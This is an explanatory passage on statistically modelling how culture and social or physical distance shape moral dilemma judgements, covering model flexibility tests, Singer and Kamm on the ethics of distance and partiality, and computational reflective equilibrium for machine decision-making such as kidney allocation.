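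About a fifth of the participants would answer again a month later. Without these repeat answers, a model can't distinguish lasting disagreement between people from changes in one person's mood, and the action bias is especially hard to measure reliably in individuals.

The statistical model would have three levels, with individuals grouped into communities and communities into countries, and would estimate how much k and b vary at each level. If they varied more between people in the same community than between countries, a person's country would be a poor predictor of their moral judgments.

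### The charge that more parameters can fit anything

The model now has rates for several kinds of distance, a term for kinship, an action bias and some local features, all of which can vary at three levels. A sceptic could object that such a model would fit any answers. Roberts and Pashler, in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, argue more generally that a close fit does not show which results a theory could not have fitted. Wilson and Collins describe the extreme case, in which a model has one parameter for every choice, set to whatever the person chose, and so fits perfectly but predicts nothing.

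Economists have turned this worry into two measurements, which Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, explains. Completeness is the share of the achievable improvement that a model delivers:

completeness = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − lowest possible error)

The baseline could be a model that predicts the same percentage for every dilemma. The lowest possible error is above zero because people disagree about identical cases. Suppose the baseline error is 0.25, the lowest possible error is 0.15 and the model's error is 0.17. The model then reduces the error by 0.08 out of a possible 0.10, so its completeness is 80 per cent.

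Restrictiveness measures how badly a model fits made-up data. The researcher generates many random patterns of answers, fits the model to each and averages the errors. A score of 0 means the model can fit anything, and a score of 1 means it fits random patterns no better than the baseline. Prospect theory, a model of risky choice, predicts how people value simple two-outcome lotteries almost as well as any method can. But its restrictiveness for those lotteries is only 0.28, so its flexibility may explain much of its success.

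In the two-parameter model, as long as k is positive, no value of b can make people more willing to sacrifice a sister than a stranger, or less willing to act when more strangers would live. Each addition to the model weakens such constraints. Liang notes that a new parameter always raises completeness and lowers restrictiveness, so the question is whether the gain is worth the loss. A kinship term that greatly improved predictions for Guangzhou and Lyon would be worth adding, but a separate exponent for every village probably would not.

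Predicting for new groups is a harder test, because extra parameters that only fit the old groups' peculiarities will make those predictions worse. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) ran such a test on choices about lotteries in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*. They collected data from 44 groups of participants, 30 of them from one study of many countries, and compared economic models with flexible machine-learning algorithms that assume nothing about how people choose. When trained and tested on the same group, the algorithms were slightly more accurate than the economic models in 38 of the 44 groups.

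The ranking changed when they trained on one group and tested on another. They divided each prediction error by the lowest error that any of their methods could achieve in the new group. The middle 90 per cent of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for one of the flexible algorithms, so prospect theory was less likely to go badly wrong.

That advantage almost disappeared among groups that had seen the same lotteries, so prospect theory's strength was in predicting choices in new lotteries rather than choices by new people. Moral judgement may behave differently, but the result suggests that researchers running the twenty-country study should hold back some kinds of case for testing, as well as some countries. If every country judges the same cases, a flexible algorithm could do well by memorising the average answer to each.

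The method of Andrews and colleagues also shows why six countries are too few. If 44 groups are a random sample, the range covering the middle 90 per cent of their errors will contain a new group's error at least 81 per cent of the time. By the same formula, this minimum falls to 72 per cent with 20 groups and 36 per cent with six.

A model can be tested on a new country in two ways. If it has no answers from that country, it has to use the average of the others, with a wide margin of error. If it has a few answers, it can use them to predict the rest, which is a better test of the equation. Suppose researchers learn how people in the new country choose between one stranger and five, between two strangers, and between a stranger and a sister whom they can save. Those three percentages fix k, b and β, which leaves no parameters to adjust when the model predicts how many people will sacrifice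 a sister for five strangers. If the model predicts 62 per cent and hardly anyone there would do it, the equation is wrong for that country, probably because it assumes that people are willing to trade a sister's life for the lives of strangers.

### Whether anyone should follow an accurate model

If the study succeeds and a hospital or carmaker wants a machine that decides as local people would, that machine would give strangers less weight than friends, and in some places much less. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether closeness is a good reason to treat people differently.

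Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) gives the best-known argument that physical distance does not reduce our duty to help. Singer wrote it while refugees in East Bengal were dying for lack of food and shelter. He argues that people who can prevent something very bad, without sacrificing anything morally significant, ought to do it. For example, someone who passes a shallow pond where a child is drowning should wade in, even though it will ruin their clothes. This principle does not mention distance, so it applies equally to a neighbour's child ten yards away and to a Bengali ten thousand miles away.

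Singer accepts that nearness can matter indirectly, because people may understand a neighbour's needs better and be surer that their help will arrive. But he argues that relief organisations with observers on the spot have removed most of this difference. A model of his view would give physical distance zero weight but keep a weight on how much good the help would do. Nagel and Waldmann's experiments suggest that ordinary people judge roughly this way when other factors are equal. Singer would not count this as support, since he says how people judge has no bearing on whether his conclusion is valid.

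Thirty years later, Singer (2004), in *Outsiders*, wrote that as far as he knew nobody had disputed his claim about distance as such. The philosopher Frances Kamm does question it. In *The new problem of distance in morality*, Kamm (2012) describes the usual form of the problem as whether people have a stronger duty to help a stranger who is physically near than one who is far away, all else equal. She tests this with two cases set in a foreign country that the decision-maker is visiting. Children are drowning, nobody else knows, and putting $500 into a machine will certainly rescue one of them. In one case the children are close by, and in the other they are in a distant part of the country. Nationality, knowledge and the chance of success are the same in both cases, so they can't explain why someone would think it worse to keep the money when the children are near.

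According to the University of Southampton's *Charity Obligations*, Kamm's explanation is that whatever is close looms larger from a person's own point of view. Morality permits people to act from that point of view, and those who do so take on strong duties to the people near them. It is hard to show that this looming larger gives people a reason to help those nearby, rather than merely causing them to. Singer had already granted that people are more likely to help someone nearby, but denied that this shows they ought to. Kamm's pair of cases isolates distance well, but it persuades only readers who feel a difference between the two cases, and the experiments give little sign that most people do.

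Partiality is easier to defend when it is based on social closeness. A parent has made commitments to a child and has a role in the child's life that no stranger shares. Even Singer's principle leaves some room for this, because it does not require people to do anything "wrong in itself", and a defender of partiality can say that neglecting one's own child is wrong in itself. The exemption would cover feeding the child before sending money abroad, but hardly buying new clothes for a child who has plenty.

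The two-parameter model favors family more strongly than most defenders of partiality would. It gives each person one weight, whether that person is being saved or killed, so a low weight on strangers makes killing a stranger to help a sister easier to justify. Someone can believe she owes her sister more help than she owes a stranger without believing she may kill the stranger to provide it. A model of that view needs one k for helping and another for harming. The shock experiments described by Yu and colleagues, in which people demanded more money to hurt a stranger than to be hurt themselves, suggest that a descriptive model needs the same distinction.

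The model also ranks people by their closeness to a particular decision-maker. A machine has no family or friends, so it is unclear whose ranking a hospital's program should use. Hospitals already face this problem with human staff. Awad and colleagues note that when intensive care runs short, most guidelines give the decisions to a clinician who is not treating any of the patients concerned, to avoid bias. An accurate model of doctors' loyalty to their own patients could help a hospital detect that loyalty in its decisions, even though the hospital wouldn't want a program to copy it.

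### Adjusting principles and judgements to each other

Singer holds his principle fixed and tells people to change their judgements. A machine that copied the public would hold people's judgements fixed and change the principle to fit them. Many philosophers prefer a method called reflective equilibrium, in which people revise either their general principles or their judgements about particular cases until the two agree.

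Awad and colleagues propose a computational version of reflective equilibrium as the core of what they call computational ethics. Researchers write moral principles as logic, equations or code, and measure moral judgements statistically in representative samples of experts and the public. They then run the principles on a growing set of test cases and look for conflicts. The work alternates between "formalize" and "evaluate" stages.

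Their main example is a program that matches donated kidneys to patients. A natural first principle is to arrange as many transplants as possible, but several sets of matches may achieve the maximum. The program could break the tie using the public's views about which patients matter most. Suppose it then favours patients in better general health, which seems reasonable, but a test on patient data shows that this disadvantages poor people, who more often have other illnesses. The researchers would then revise the principle and test it again.

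A fitted model of culture and distance would supply the measured judgements for such a process. Suppose the public in some country wants doctors to favour local patients over patients from far away, while the written principle says location is irrelevant. Researchers could first check whether the preference depends on a mistake. Awad and colleagues discuss programming machines with what people would believe if they were not ignorant or confused, and point out that most people don't know how painful and inconvenient dialysis is. If the preference for local patients disappears once people learn that a kidney survives the journey, they were worried about wasting organs, and the principle can stay as it is. If the preference remains, researchers have to revise the principle or set the judgement aside.

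The preference for relatives might be resolved differently. Most people would probably reject both a rule that forbids parents to put their children first and a rule that lets surgeons do so when they allocate kidneys. Researchers could replace both rules with a principle that permits partiality in private life and forbids it in public office, then test it on hard cases, such as a village nurse who is related to half of her patients. In communities where most people are related, people may not accept the distinction between private life and public office.

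That possibility raises the question of whose judgements count. Groups A and B might agree on a rule for sacrificing one stranger to save five, since they give the same answers in that case, and later find that they disagree about families. Awad and colleagues suggest using voting methods and public deliberation when ethical theory gives no clear answer. They also warn that the researchers likely to dominate this work come mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. These researchers would choose the test cases and strongly influence which conflicts lead to a change of principle, so local interviews matter as much here as in fitting the model.

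The method has no rule for deciding which side should give way, and Awad and colleagues say its practical steps remain to be worked out. They also worry that researchers will neglect moral ideas that are hard to put into equations. One question they leave open is what a computational approach can do when two genuine values have no common measure, such as the greatest good for everyone and a person's obligations to close relatives.
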